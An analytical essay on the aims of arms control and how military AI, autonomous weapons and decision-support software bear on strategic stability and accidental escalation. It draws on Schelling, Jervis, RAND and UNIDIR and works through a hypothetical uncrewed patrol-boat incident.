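# The objectives of arms control, and how military AI affects strategic stability and accidental escalation

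## What arms control is meant to achieve

Arms control is cooperation between rival states over their weapons and armed forces to make war between them less likely or less destructive. The best-known examples are treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 confined nuclear tests to underground sites. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, their defences against such missiles. The textbook *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) defines the term more widely, as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability, including informal and verbal agreements. A hotline between capitals also counts as arms control. Diplomats call it a confidence-building measure, which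 is a usually voluntary step that reduces the risk of rivals misreading each other.

Armed forces now use machine-learning software to sort intelligence, suggest targets and, in some cases, direct weapons. Whether arms control can usefully address such software depends on what arms control is meant to achieve, and people disagree about that.

### Why enemies cooperate on weapons

A state that arms to defend itself can rarely prove that it has no other aim. Its rival sees the new missiles, assumes they are meant for attack and builds more of its own, which leaves both states poorer and more fearful. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Larsen and Wirtz describe arms control as an attempt to limit its damage.

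For most of the 1950s, few people in Washington thought the superpowers could do much about the problem together. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1991) recalls that most supporters of disarmament believed political reconciliation either had to come before disarmament or would result from it. Hardly anyone thought of disarmament and military planning as parts of one subject.

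In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling listed interests that Washington and Moscow shared despite their hostility. Both would gain if striking first brought less advantage, because that advantage made war more likely even when both sides had it. Both wanted to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, a panic or a loss of control over their own forces. Neither wanted a third country to draw it into a war, and both could save money on programmes that merely cancelled each other out. Pursuing these interests did not require trust, and Schelling thought that open distrust made an understanding easier to reach. His example was ancient despots who hated one another but still exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass.

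Jervis explains why it was bold of Schelling and his colleagues to claim that the superpowers had common interests in military policy. Even convinced cold warriors accepted that the two sides might have a few interests in common, but military policy was where their conflict looked most complete. The argument works only if both sides can lose the same war. If generals expect the next war to have a winner, anything that weakens the enemy helps, and there is nothing to negotiate about. Nuclear weapons made that expectation much harder to hold, so good military policy could include reassuring the enemy that no attack was coming.

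Arms control is therefore different from disarmament. The test of an agreement is its effect on the likelihood and violence of war, so a good one may leave the parties with more weapons, or different ones. Schelling warned that it might cost more than having no agreement. An agreement also does not have to be written. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had gone some time without testing nuclear weapons, though they had signed no agreement. Each held back because the other would probably resume testing if it did, and Schelling counted this as arms control.

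He also admitted that it is hard to tell a good measure from a bad one. Whether a reconnaissance satellite is welcome depends on whether it does more to warn the defender or to find targets for the attacker, and the answer could change within a year.

### The three aims of 1961

Schelling and Morton Halperin set out these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which gave the field its usual list of purposes. Michael Krepon's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018) summarises those purposes as avoiding a war that neither side wants, making the arms race cheaper and less dangerous, and keeping any war that does break out as limited as possible.

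Others drew up similar lists but weighted the aims differently. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, added that preparing for war is morally wrong. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn included saving money but ranked it lower. Bernard Brodie, another strategist, largely reversed the order in 1976. He thought war between the superpowers extremely unlikely, doubted that arms control could do much to change the odds, and believed that only very small arsenals would limit the destruction. He therefore had the most sympathy for the aim of saving money.

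Arms control mostly failed to save money. Krepon calls that aim fanciful, except in the case of the ABM Treaty, because governments bought new weapons to win Senate votes for the treaties and then bought more to exploit or counter the loopholes. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) lists weapons the United States paid for after 1972, including the MX missile, the Trident D-5, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. The stealth, accuracy and speed of these weapons arguably made the nuclear balance more dangerous.

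The record on the first aim, preventing war, looks better, since the superpowers never fought each other. But there was no Cold War without treaties for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties contributed. The aim of limiting the violence of a nuclear war has never been tested. Krepon thinks the only way to achieve it was to prevent the first explosion.

### Stability, with two small forces

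Much of what the first two aims describe is called strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up forces against each other. Crisis stability means little incentive to strike first once a confrontation is under way, and arms-race stability means little incentive to build up forces.

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have 100 missiles, and each missile carries three warheads. The missiles stand in the open at known sites, and one warhead is enough to destroy one missile. North can fire 34 missiles, destroy all 100 of South's and keep 66. South can do the same to North. In a crisis, each government knows that whoever attacks first will have 66 missiles left against none, and each knows that the other knows this too. A leader who thinks war is probably coming therefore has a reason to attack first, even if he would much prefer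 peace. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

If the missiles are instead on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike would destroy none of them. If North struck first, it would use up a third of its force, still face all 100 of South's missiles and then lose its cities. Both governments can therefore wait, check a doubtful warning and give diplomats time to negotiate.

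In the mixed case, South's missiles are at sea while North's stay in the open. North cannot disarm South, but its own missiles are an easy target. South is tempted to destroy them, and North, knowing this, is tempted to fire them first. Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, described such vulnerable first-strike weapons as the villains in the strategic writing of his day, because they tempted the other side to pre-empt. South should therefore want North's missiles to be safe, odd as that sounds. Jervis notes that early writers on arms control rarely said this so bluntly about Soviet missiles.

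The same arithmetic drives the arms race. If both sides keep their missiles in the open and North has 300 warheads, South needs more than 300 missiles to be sure that some survive. But at three warheads each, those missiles carry more than 900 warheads, which threaten North far more than South's original force did, so North has to build more too. If the missiles are on submarines, extra missiles on one side do not endanger those on the other, so neither side has a military need to match the other's increases.

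Arms control concerns military activities as well as weapons. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, points out that steps each army considers routine preparation for a possible war can conflict with the political effort to prevent it.

The two-part definition usually covers only nuclear weapons. The PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) ranks it among the narrowest available and attributes it to comments by Edward Warner, a US Defense Department representative in the New START treaty talks. Gavin quotes the physicist James Acton as saying that advocates of strategic stability have never agreed on a definition, where they have offered one at all. In this report, strategic stability also covers conventional forces, since firing conventional missiles first can also bring an advantage.

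### The four objectives of 2020

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, took up the question of purposes again when it looked at AI in military decision-making. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, named four objectives:

- Stability: to take away incentives to attack first, to prevent accidental war, and to make escalation, intended or unintended, less likely by making military behaviour more predictable and transparent.
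- Safety: to reduce the risks that come with military operations.
- Legality: to ensure compatibility with international law, notably human rights law and international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight.
- Efficacy: to give states enough incentive to put the controls into practice and to behave as the controls require.

These four objectives are one team's synthesis rather than a settled canon. Their report selects them as "particularly salient" from what it describes as a vast literature with differing views, and it cites no source for the selection. Elsewhere it calls them the traditional objectives of arms control, which is too strong, because anyone who learned the subject from Schelling and Halperin would recognise the first but not the other three.

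The newer list of objectives drops saving money without explanation, though the Cold War record gives reason enough. It adds legality, as one would expect from a UN institute writing after the campaign against landmines had produced a treaty on humanitarian grounds. Limiting the violence of war is no longer listed separately, but what remains of it falls mostly under legality, because humanitarian law restricts whom armies may attack and by what means.

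Safety is new as a separate item, but Schelling already wanted retaliatory forces to be less prone to accidents, chiefly because an accident might start a war. Under the 2020 definition, an accident is a safety problem even if no war follows, as when a system mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. Accidental war still falls under stability.

A government can want stability, safety or lawful conduct for its own sake, but efficacy is a condition that any control must meet to achieve any of them. Calling efficacy an objective does little harm as long as nobody counts a treaty as a success merely because states signed it and complied.

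### Where the objectives conflict

Persi Paoli and colleagues set the four side by side and do not say which should give way. Often one must.

A conventional missile that almost never malfunctions, lands within a few metres of its target and kills hardly any civilians would satisfy both a military lawyer and a safety engineer. But if it can also destroy the other side's missile silos, it gives an advantage to whichever side fires first. Schelling described the reverse case in 1960. He argued that weapons that could devastate cities but not destroy the enemy's missiles were stabilising, because they were useful for little except retaliation. Such weapons are also among the hardest to reconcile with humanitarian law.

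Safety and stability can also conflict. An army that stores its warheads away from its missiles almost eliminates the risk of an accidental launch. But it also concentrates the warheads in a few places where an enemy could destroy them, and moving them to the missiles during a crisis looks like preparation for an attack.

Efficacy is hard to reconcile with the rest, because the controls that states will accept tend to be weak. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect voluntary measures to have the best chances in the short term, but admit that such measures can be hard to verify and enforce. The difficulty is worse with AI, because outsiders need access to a system to test it properly and few armies will grant it. A substantive safety measure may therefore never win the defence ministry's approval. Schelling also noticed that once analysts narrow a proposal enough to evaluate it, it often favours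 one side too plainly for the other to sign.

### Is stability the right goal?

Jervis accepted the logic of crisis stability but doubted that it addressed the main danger. He argued that states start wars for political reasons, such as territory, dominance or ideology. He found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have gone back to the old peace if they could. He thought the progress of the late 1980s supported this view, because obstacles that had seemed enormous under Brezhnev vanished when Gorbachev changed Soviet politics, and ingenious weapons limits had little to do with it.

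He also found a gap in the standard calculation, which compares the result of striking first with the result of striking second but leaves out how well each state expects to do if nobody strikes. A government that is satisfied with its prospects may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage, while one that expects steady decline may attack for a small advantage. Adjusting missile silos will not improve the second government's view of its future.

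Too much stability can also be a problem. If both sides feel sure that a nuclear war will not happen, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. Schelling and Halperin anticipated this and thought that more local wars could be acceptable if total war became less likely. Jervis argued further that leaders are careful in large part because they fear events might run out of control, so arms control that removed this fear entirely would undermine some of the stability it created.

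Gavin disputes the history on which the theory rests. Schelling's generation believed that mobilisation schedules had forced governments into war in 1914, and that the attack on Pearl Harbor came without warning. Gavin writes that most historians now explain the First World War by deliberate political decisions, and that Japan attacked after American demands that both governments understood would make war very likely. He adds that Schelling did not follow his own advice. In July 1961, months after *Strategy and Arms Control* had circulated in the incoming Kennedy administration, Schelling sent the president a memo on the Berlin crisis. In it he made the highly destabilising recommendation that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to frighten Moscow with the risk of general war, and only secondarily to destroy targets.

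In Gavin's account, a political bargain settled the Berlin question in 1963. The Soviet Union dropped its demands on the city, and the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority at the time, so by the textbook definition there was little or no strategic stability. Relations then deteriorated after the treaties of 1972 had supposedly secured that stability. The promise to protect West Germany also depended on American willingness to use nuclear weapons first. If Washington had fully accepted that each superpower could destroy the other, it might have stabilized the balance with Moscow but pushed its allies to build their own nuclear weapons.

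Krepon defends arms control against people who credit deterrence alone with keeping the peace. He replies that deterrence consists of threats, and that nuclear threats are themselves dangerous. He notes that practical steps against accidents tended to come at the same time as the treaties. The superpowers finalised their agreement to avoid incidents at sea in 1972, the year of the first missile limits, and set up centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, the year they banned intermediate-range missiles. This is only a correlation, and better relations could explain both the treaties and the practical steps. Krepon also concedes that governments see least use in arms control when friction between them is highest.

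The critics are convincing about how wars have usually begun. Their evidence carries less weight for a nuclear crisis, or for weapons that react faster than a cabinet can meet, because most of those wars began among leaders who had time to deliberate and thought they had something to gain. Jervis himself makes the case for crisis stability when he grants that it is hard to see how a ruinous war could start unless somebody believes it is inevitable and would rather go first. He also gives an example of leaders losing control of events during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. The incident convinced Kennedy that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

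Stability is worth having, but it is no substitute for settling the rivals' disputes. Larsen and Wirtz quote a similarly modest view, that arms control can make a hostile relationship somewhat more predictable but cannot create peace by itself. Agreements on military software should be judged by the same standard.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and escalation

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that classifies, predicts or recommends while a human formally decides. It might pick out tanks in drone footage, forecast an adversary's next move or propose a list of targets.

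Diplomats have focused mostly on weapons rather than on decision-support software. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates the wider discussion from 2023, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine made policymakers look harder at decision support in 2025. Persi Paoli and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that neglecting it was a mistake. Such software seems to raise fewer legal and ethical problems because a person always stands between it and the use of force, and armies can adopt it quickly and with less testing because it is not a weapon. Yet an officer who receives a wrong classification may make a terrible decision without knowing about the error. A SIPRI paper on AI and nuclear risk (2025) adds that such systems may push leaders to react faster and so raise the risk of miscalculation.

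The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is not always sharp. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats the two separately, but it also covers "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final part of an attack, for instance because the weapon has lost contact with its operator. Whether a human chose that target depends on how much the software had to determine without the operator after contact was lost.

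Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It is deliberate when a decision-maker chooses an act knowing that the other side will see it as escalation. It is inadvertent when a decision-maker intends the act but does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory, as when an army moves troops for an exercise and its neighbour takes the exercise for an invasion. Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader intended, such as a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised attack. The shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba was accidental escalation. Unintended escalation covers both the inadvertent and the accidental kind.

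Other writers use these words more loosely. Gavin, for example, applies "inadvertent escalation" to any limited conflict that gets out of control. The stricter definitions all depend on what someone intended, which is why Persi Paoli and colleagues think handing decisions to algorithms makes the distinction between safety and stability less clear.

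## Why delegation blurs accidental and intentional escalation

Persi Paoli and colleagues need only two sentences to argue that AI blurs the line between safety and stability. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. With traditional physical systems, safety is a matter of risk, such as the risk that a shell explodes inside the gun.
2. Stability is a matter of escalation, and people normally take escalation to be intentional, because they assume that humans make the final decisions.
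3. Armed forces are delegating more authority to AI systems, and the operators may know too little about those systems.
4. An algorithm that behaves unpredictably can therefore cause escalation that nobody intended.

### Was there ever a clear line?

The second premise does not fit the report's definition of stability, which covers preventing "accidental war" and reducing the risk of "intended or unintended" escalation. Under that definition, stability concerns more than what people choose. The report's opening summary leaves out "intended or unintended", which makes the mismatch harder to notice, but it keeps accidental war.

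In their defence, they say only that people "normally" and "implicitly" treat escalation as intentional. They offer no evidence for this, though it may be true of many diplomats. But Schelling was already worried in 1960 about wars that began with a false alarm or a loss of control. Jozef Goldblat's guide to arms control, which they quote at the head of the same chapter, also lists measures to reduce the risk of accidental war.

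Safety and stability have also always been able to fail together, because safety mostly concerns how a harm comes about and stability concerns whether states end up fighting. A radar fault that started a war would have been a failure of both in 1960, just as it would be now. A later UNIDIR study, Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023), handles this better. It puts technical failures, deliberate attacks on AI systems and misuse by their operators in one group of risks, and miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons in another. Puscas describes how the first group can lead to the second, as when a system that is not robust malfunctions and one state misjudges another. This account keeps the two groups separate while linking them causally, and it preserves everything useful in the 2020 argument.

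Part of that argument holds despite the objection. Persi Paoli and colleagues rely on predictable behaviour to prevent escalation, and that remedy gets weaker if armies field systems whose behaviour their own operators cannot predict, whatever the problem is called. Delegation also blurs the distinction between intentional and accidental escalation.

### Why strategists sort escalation by intent

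Strategists drew that distinction long before military AI became a concern. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. His example was a war in Europe in which NATO attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic Ocean. NATO would have had sound conventional reasons for both, but Moscow would have been losing its early warning and its means of nuclear retaliation at the same time. It might have used nuclear weapons for fear of soon being unable to retaliate. Posen (1992) expanded the argument into a book, *Inadvertent Escalation*, which described such escalation as a natural accompaniment of conventional warfare, distinct from both accident and deliberate preference.

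In Posen's scenario, NATO escalates inadvertently, but the Soviet leaders who then fire a nuclear weapon do so deliberately, however frightened they are. "Inadvertent" and "deliberate" therefore describe one side's act, and a single crisis can contain several kinds of escalation.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, sorts escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental kinds and explains why the sorting has practical value. Each kind calls for a different remedy:

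- Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. The remedy for deliberate escalation is deterrence, or some reward for restraint.
- American-led forces escalated inadvertently in 1950 when they advanced into North Korea and brought China into the war. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. Nobody can deter a government from a choice it does not know it is making, so the remedy is to inform it.
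- German bombers escalated accidentally on 24 August 1940, when they hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The remedies here are reliable equipment, good procedures and competent crews. RAND also counts as accidental the acts of subordinates who misunderstand their leaders or ignore them, and for these it recommends clearer orders.

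The remedies for accidental and intentional escalation can conflict. A government that reassures its rival to prevent a misunderstanding may also signal that it is reluctant to fight, and so invite a deliberate attack. It is therefore useful for governments to know which kind of escalation they face.

### One burst of gunfire, four causes

Suppose North and South both claim a stretch of sea, and North patrols it with armed boats that carry no crew. One morning one of these boats fires a burst into the water just ahead of a patrol ship from South. The splashes look the same in each of the following cases:

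- A direct order. North's president tells her navy to fire, knowing that South will see this as escalation, because she hopes to frighten the ship away. This is deliberate escalation.
- A misread rule. The president has approved a standing rule under which the boats warn any foreign ship that comes within two miles and fire ahead of it if it keeps coming. She expects them to do this to South's ships and regards it as ordinary policing. South takes the burst for the start of an attempt to seize the area and sends warships. This is inadvertent escalation.
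- A wrong identification. The president has allowed the boats to fire only at other uncrewed boats. In low sun and heavy spray, the image classifier labels South's patrol ship as one. This is accidental escalation.
- A rescue. The two-mile rule is in force, and South's ship is heading for a capsized fishing boat with men in the water, so its captain ignores the warning. The software identifies the ship correctly, measures the distance correctly and fires, exactly as its designers built it to do. Nobody who wrote, tested or approved the rule had thought of a rescue, and every one of them would have held fire.

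Much the same misreading happened in Bosnia in 1995, when NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target because they suited the job, and Serb leaders took the new weapon for a major escalation. RAND uses the case to show that escalation thresholds exist in people's minds and that two sides may not see the same ones.

The rescue is harder to classify. The president intended the rule but not this shot, which she would have forbidden if asked. If we judge by the rule, the case looks inadvertent, since she chose the rule and misjudged where it would lead. But a leader who escalates inadvertently usually knows what her forces are doing and misjudges how the rival will react. This president would have predicted South's anger if she had known about the shot.

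If the case is classified by the shot itself, it is accidental, because no responsible leader intended the shot. "Accidental" fits better than "intentional", but still poorly. Nothing broke, nobody operated the boat badly and nobody disobeyed, so the usual remedies for accidents would do little. Making the boat more reliable, for example, would not have prevented the burst.

Researchers on AI safety would call the rescue an accident. Persi Paoli and colleagues borrow a definition from that field, under which an accident is any unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Strategists use the word more narrowly, and this difference probably causes some of the confusion between safety and stability.

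*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how an autonomous system may follow its programming without malfunctioning and still do something its commander would not have wanted a human to do in the same situation. Commanders cannot anticipate every situation that forces will meet in a contested area. When they send autonomous systems there during a crisis, they commit in advance to certain actions that they may not want to take when the moment comes.

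*Dangerous Thresholds* allows for such cases without mentioning AI. It treats its three kinds of escalation as ideal types and notes that a policy can make escalatory accidents more likely without being escalatory itself. The two-mile rule is an example of such a policy.

How much blame the president deserves depends on what she knew when she approved the rule. Her staff may have assured her that they had covered every likely situation, or they may have told her that they had not, and she went ahead because the boats were cheap. She may also have wanted South to worry that a boat would fire at the wrong moment. RAND calls this last policy brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of disaster, and counts it as deliberate escalation. The software and the shot are identical in all three cases. To prevent such a shot, somebody must search for the missing situations before the president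 approves the rule, or a person must be able to stop the boat from firing.

That person does not remove the difficulty if he relies on software to tell him what is happening. Suppose an officer on shore has to confirm each burst, and his screen wrongly labels South's ship "hostile, attacking". If he confirms, he has chosen the act, but because of false information. RAND notes that deliberate escalation in response to a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. The officer may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

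### Why nobody may foresee the shot

The rescue example requires no machine learning. A programmer could write the two-mile rule in a few lines, and CNAS notes that even rule-based systems can be complex enough to surprise their users. Delegation itself therefore makes such a shot hard to classify. Machine learning adds to the difficulty by making unforeseen acts more likely.

One is that a military task often lacks a clear criterion of success. There is a right answer to whether a photograph contains a dog, but often not to whether a ship is committing a hostile act. Two competent officers may watch the same manoeuvre and disagree, perhaps because one of them knows the local customs. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that a classifier will still produce only one of the two interpretations, and a user who does not know this will take a contestable reading for a fact. If North replaced its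 two-mile rule with a classifier for "hostile approach", the programmers would no longer have to anticipate rescues specifically, but they would also no longer know what rule the system was applying.

Training data cause further problems because a system learns from past examples, and a crisis is by definition unlike most of the past. CNAS adds that there may be hardly any examples of the rarest and most important events, such as a nuclear attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how performance can drop sharply in conditions outside the training data, even when the change would seem irrelevant to a person. Testing does not always reveal this problem and can even make it worse. If engineers train a weapon on data from many climates but then test and adjust it only in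 temperate Europe, it may perform worse in the tropics, where it once did well. Performance can also decline after deployment without the operators noticing. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the quality, availability and bias of data as sources of unpredictable results.

An enemy may also deliberately cause the error. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered the surface of a plastic turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle. Others put tape on a stop sign so that a system read it as a yield sign. People often cannot see anything wrong with such objects. Persi Paoli and colleagues worry that an army could use the same technique to make its opponent's software misjudge an area, so that the opponent kills civilians or its own troops. A third country that wanted North and South to fight could also alter the look of a fishing boat so that North's software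 fired on it. The third country would then have intended the escalation, although nobody in North or South had. Schelling had already described the danger of a third country drawing rivals into war, and this technique would be a new way to do it.

Engineers could deal with many of these faults if they could read a trained system as they read ordinary code. They mostly cannot do this with deep learning, the method behind most current AI, because the system's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values. Neither its users nor its developers can easily say why it gave a particular answer. Military secrecy adds to the problem, so Persi Paoli and colleagues speak of a "double black box", an opaque system inside an opaque organisation. North's system is hard for its own engineers to understand, and secrecy makes it harder still for everyone in South.

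Systems that work well separately may still interact in harmful ways. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, high-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another's orders, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000, and American markets lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Persi Paoli and colleagues think that similar interactions could arise among the systems of one army, between allies or between enemies, and happen too fast for people to intervene. Interactions between enemies are the hardest to test for because neither side will share its software with the other.

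The evidence for this is uneven. The turtle, stop sign and Flash Crash examples are real, but they come from laboratories, roads and markets rather than military operations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the risks are already visible in deployed weapons, though they illustrate them mostly with scenarios, such as a border robot that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. There is good reason to expect learned systems to surprise their users in a crisis, but none of these works includes an estimate of how often they would.

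### Predictable to whom?

Holland Michel (2020) asks in *The Black Box, Unlocked* what it means to call a military AI system predictable, and how predictable it has to be for a given use. A further question is who should be able to predict the system's behavior. At least three people have an interest in what North's boat will do, and they know different things.

The operator has seen the boat fire in exercises and may be able to predict within a few metres when it will do so. The president knows only what she approved, which may be a page of general language about defending territorial waters. South's captain has seen neither the page nor the exercises, and has to guess from how the boats behaved last month.

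A weapon can be entirely predictable to one group involved in its use and unpredictable to the others. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives an example from 1914, when the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, ordered the army to carry out its mobilisation plan. The plan sent troops into Belgium to seize Liège, which would bring Britain into the war, and keeping Britain out was a central aim of his diplomacy. The officers who had written the plan knew what it involved, but according to the study, only the German army could have explained this to him.

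Safety depends chiefly on how well the operator can predict what the system will do. Whether a leader can control escalation, and whether it is fair to hold her responsible for it, depend on how well she can predict it herself. For crisis stability, the adversary's ability to predict it matters at least as much, because he decides whether to shoot back. Persi Paoli and colleagues call for more predictability without saying who should be able to make the predictions, and improving one person's foresight does not necessarily improve anyone else's. For example, North could test its boats for years, until its operators knew every reaction, without South becoming any better at predicting them.

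North could also publish the rule. South's captains would then know to stay more than two miles away, and fewer of them would draw fire by mistake. But they would also know how to provoke gunfire on camera when it suited them, and how close they could come without risk. Armies have long kept their rules for opening fire at least partly secret for such reasons. With a learned system, North might not have the choice, because it could publish the training method and test results but could not state the rule.

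### What the rival can know

South sees splashes in the water and has to decide whether the president ordered the burst, whether she regards it as routine, or whether something went wrong. If it mistakes an accident for an attack, it may start the fight that both sides wanted to avoid. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses control of the water and invites another burst.

North would blame the algorithm if it had caused the shot, but might also blame it for a shot North had ordered. Suppose South's analysts begin with a 30 per cent chance that nobody ordered the shot. If North would blame the software after every incident, deliberate or not, the analysts learn nothing from the excuse and should keep their estimate at 30 per cent. If North would tell this lie after only half of its deliberate shots, the chance that the excuse is true rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), or about 46 per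 cent. South should still think it slightly more likely than not that North ordered the shot. If a government has lied this way before, others will not believe it when its software really does fail.

This gives leaders a new temptation to pass off deliberate escalation as an accident. A president who denies giving an order to a crewed ship has to blame a captain, who can dispute her account and may have a recording of the order. If she blames software, there is no captain to dispute it. She could use the boats to test how South reacts to gunfire, then apologise for a technical fault if it reacts badly. *AI and International Stability* discusses only cases in which the leader is honest but the rival cannot tell a signal from an accident. False excuses seem at least as dangerous, because each one also makes true explanations harder to believe.

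North can make an honest excuse more believable by doing something that would harm its interests if it were lying. It could withdraw the boats, pay for the damage or show South the boat's records. The records would be the best evidence, but South might also learn from them how to deceive the classifier, so North's navy would object. Withdrawing the boats may be hard, because a boat without a radio link cannot receive an order to stop, and CNAS notes that armies want autonomy partly so that vehicles can carry on without one. If a second boat fires an hour after North's president has apologised for the first, South will probably conclude that the apology was false. In the War of 1812, the Battle of New Orleans was fought after a peace treaty had been signed, because news travelled so slowly.

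### Mines and disobedient captains

These problems are not entirely new. An admiral who lays a naval mine does not choose which ship it sinks. A government that authorises a submarine captain to fire if he loses contact with the capital also approves a rule without knowing when it will apply. Officers acted against their leaders' wishes before military AI, as when a Soviet officer shot down the U-2 over Cuba. CNAS concedes that uncertainty over whether an act reflects the leaders' wishes is not novel. If strategists have managed with mines and disobedient officers, one may ask why they need a new category for an autonomous patrol boat.

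They probably do not need one. The minefield raises the same difficulty as the rescue, because a navy intends to lay the mines but does not intend any particular sinking. Machine learning could still make this old problem much larger. A mine follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and an enemy who knows where the minefield is can sail around it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same point about the Harpy, an Israeli weapon of the late 1980s that flies around until it finds a radar and then attacks it. The Harpy chooses its target without a human, but its tracking function is simple and its behaviour is predictable. A modern targeting model may do far more, and its behaviour cannot be described in one sentence.

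Unlike North's boat, a human captain can use judgment. CNAS gives the example of an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A decent officer can interpret that order, and can ignore an instruction that has stopped making sense. In the rescue, a human captain under the same two-mile rule would almost certainly have seen the men in the water and held his fire, and his admiral would have approved.

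The number of boats running the same software also matters. Suppose North has 40 boats and each meets five ships a day. If the software makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 encounters, North should still expect one about every 50 days. Human captains with the same error rate would make just as many mistakes, but theirs would mostly be unrelated. Because all 40 boats run the same software, they can all make the same mistake at once. If South repaints its ships in a way that confuses the classifier, every boat that meets one may fire on the same morning, and North will find it very hard to persuade South that this was a coincidence.

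People are not always safer than software. Officers panic, take revenge and fall asleep. CNAS observes that software has no fear and can be exposed to more risk, so North could forbid its uncrewed boats ever to fire first and accept the loss of a few. That order would be much harder to give if the boats had crews. The argument about intent does not establish whether a navy with many such boats would have more dangerous incidents than one with many nervous officers. That depends on the rule the boats follow, how they are tested and the conditions at sea.

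Even a bad incident need not lead to war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the website of MIT's Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. Jervis thought much the same. A burst from a patrol boat would ordinarily begin a dispute in which people on both sides then made choices, as British and German leaders did after the bombs fell on London in 1940. But *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that escalation can happen by accident, while accidental de-escalation is practically unheard of. Unplanned acts therefore don't cancel each other out. The more of them there are, the more escalation leaders have to reverse deliberately, and they can do that only if they have time to act between one shot and the next.

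## What strategic theory predicts about speed and automation

Autonomous weapons could cut the time between one shot and the next to a fraction of a second. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a crisis in which two rivals have sent swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for orders may not survive an attack, so each side's software has to evade or shoot back almost at once. The software might then react to sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, or to a sudden turn by the other swarm. Altmann and Sauer conclude that such weapons would make accidental war more likely and would also increase the temptation to start a war deliberately.

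Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024, is less sure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he finds logical arguments on both sides about AI and nuclear weapons, and thinks nobody yet has the evidence to choose between them. Strategists therefore argue mostly from models simple enough to work through by hand. Each model's result depends on one or two assumptions that a critic can attack.

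### When fear becomes a reason to attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling wanted to know whether two calculating people could reason themselves into a gunfight this way.

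He gave each side a score. Peace is worth 1 to both. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, its victim gets −*h*, and if both attack at once each gets 0. As long as *h* is less than 1, both prefer peace to any other outcome. But there is some probability *p* that South will attack anyway, through a blunder or madness, or because it secretly prefers war. North's expected scores are then:

- if it waits: (1 − *p*) − *ph*
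- if it attacks: (1 − *p*)*h*

Waiting is better only while *p* < 1 − *h*. The more of South's forces a surprise attack would destroy, the closer *h* comes to 1 and the lower the risk of a Southern attack at which North should strike first. For example, if *h* is 0.5, North should wait unless it thinks South is more likely than not to attack. If *h* is 0.9, North should attack if it thinks the chance of a Southern attack is above 10 per cent.

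Oddly, fear does not spiral in Schelling's model. Suppose each side knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. If both probabilities are below the limit, each side can work out that the other is not frightened enough to strike, so thinking about the other's fear does not increase its own. If either probability is above the limit, both sides attack immediately.

A small fear of attack grows if it makes each side more likely to attack, as it does with nervous people. Schelling found that the same thing can happen to a calm government that relies on an imperfect warning system. Setting the system to require less evidence makes it less likely to miss a real attack but produces more false alarms, each of which may set off a mistaken "retaliation". A government that becomes more afraid will normally require less evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its rival and gives the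 rival a reason to do the same.

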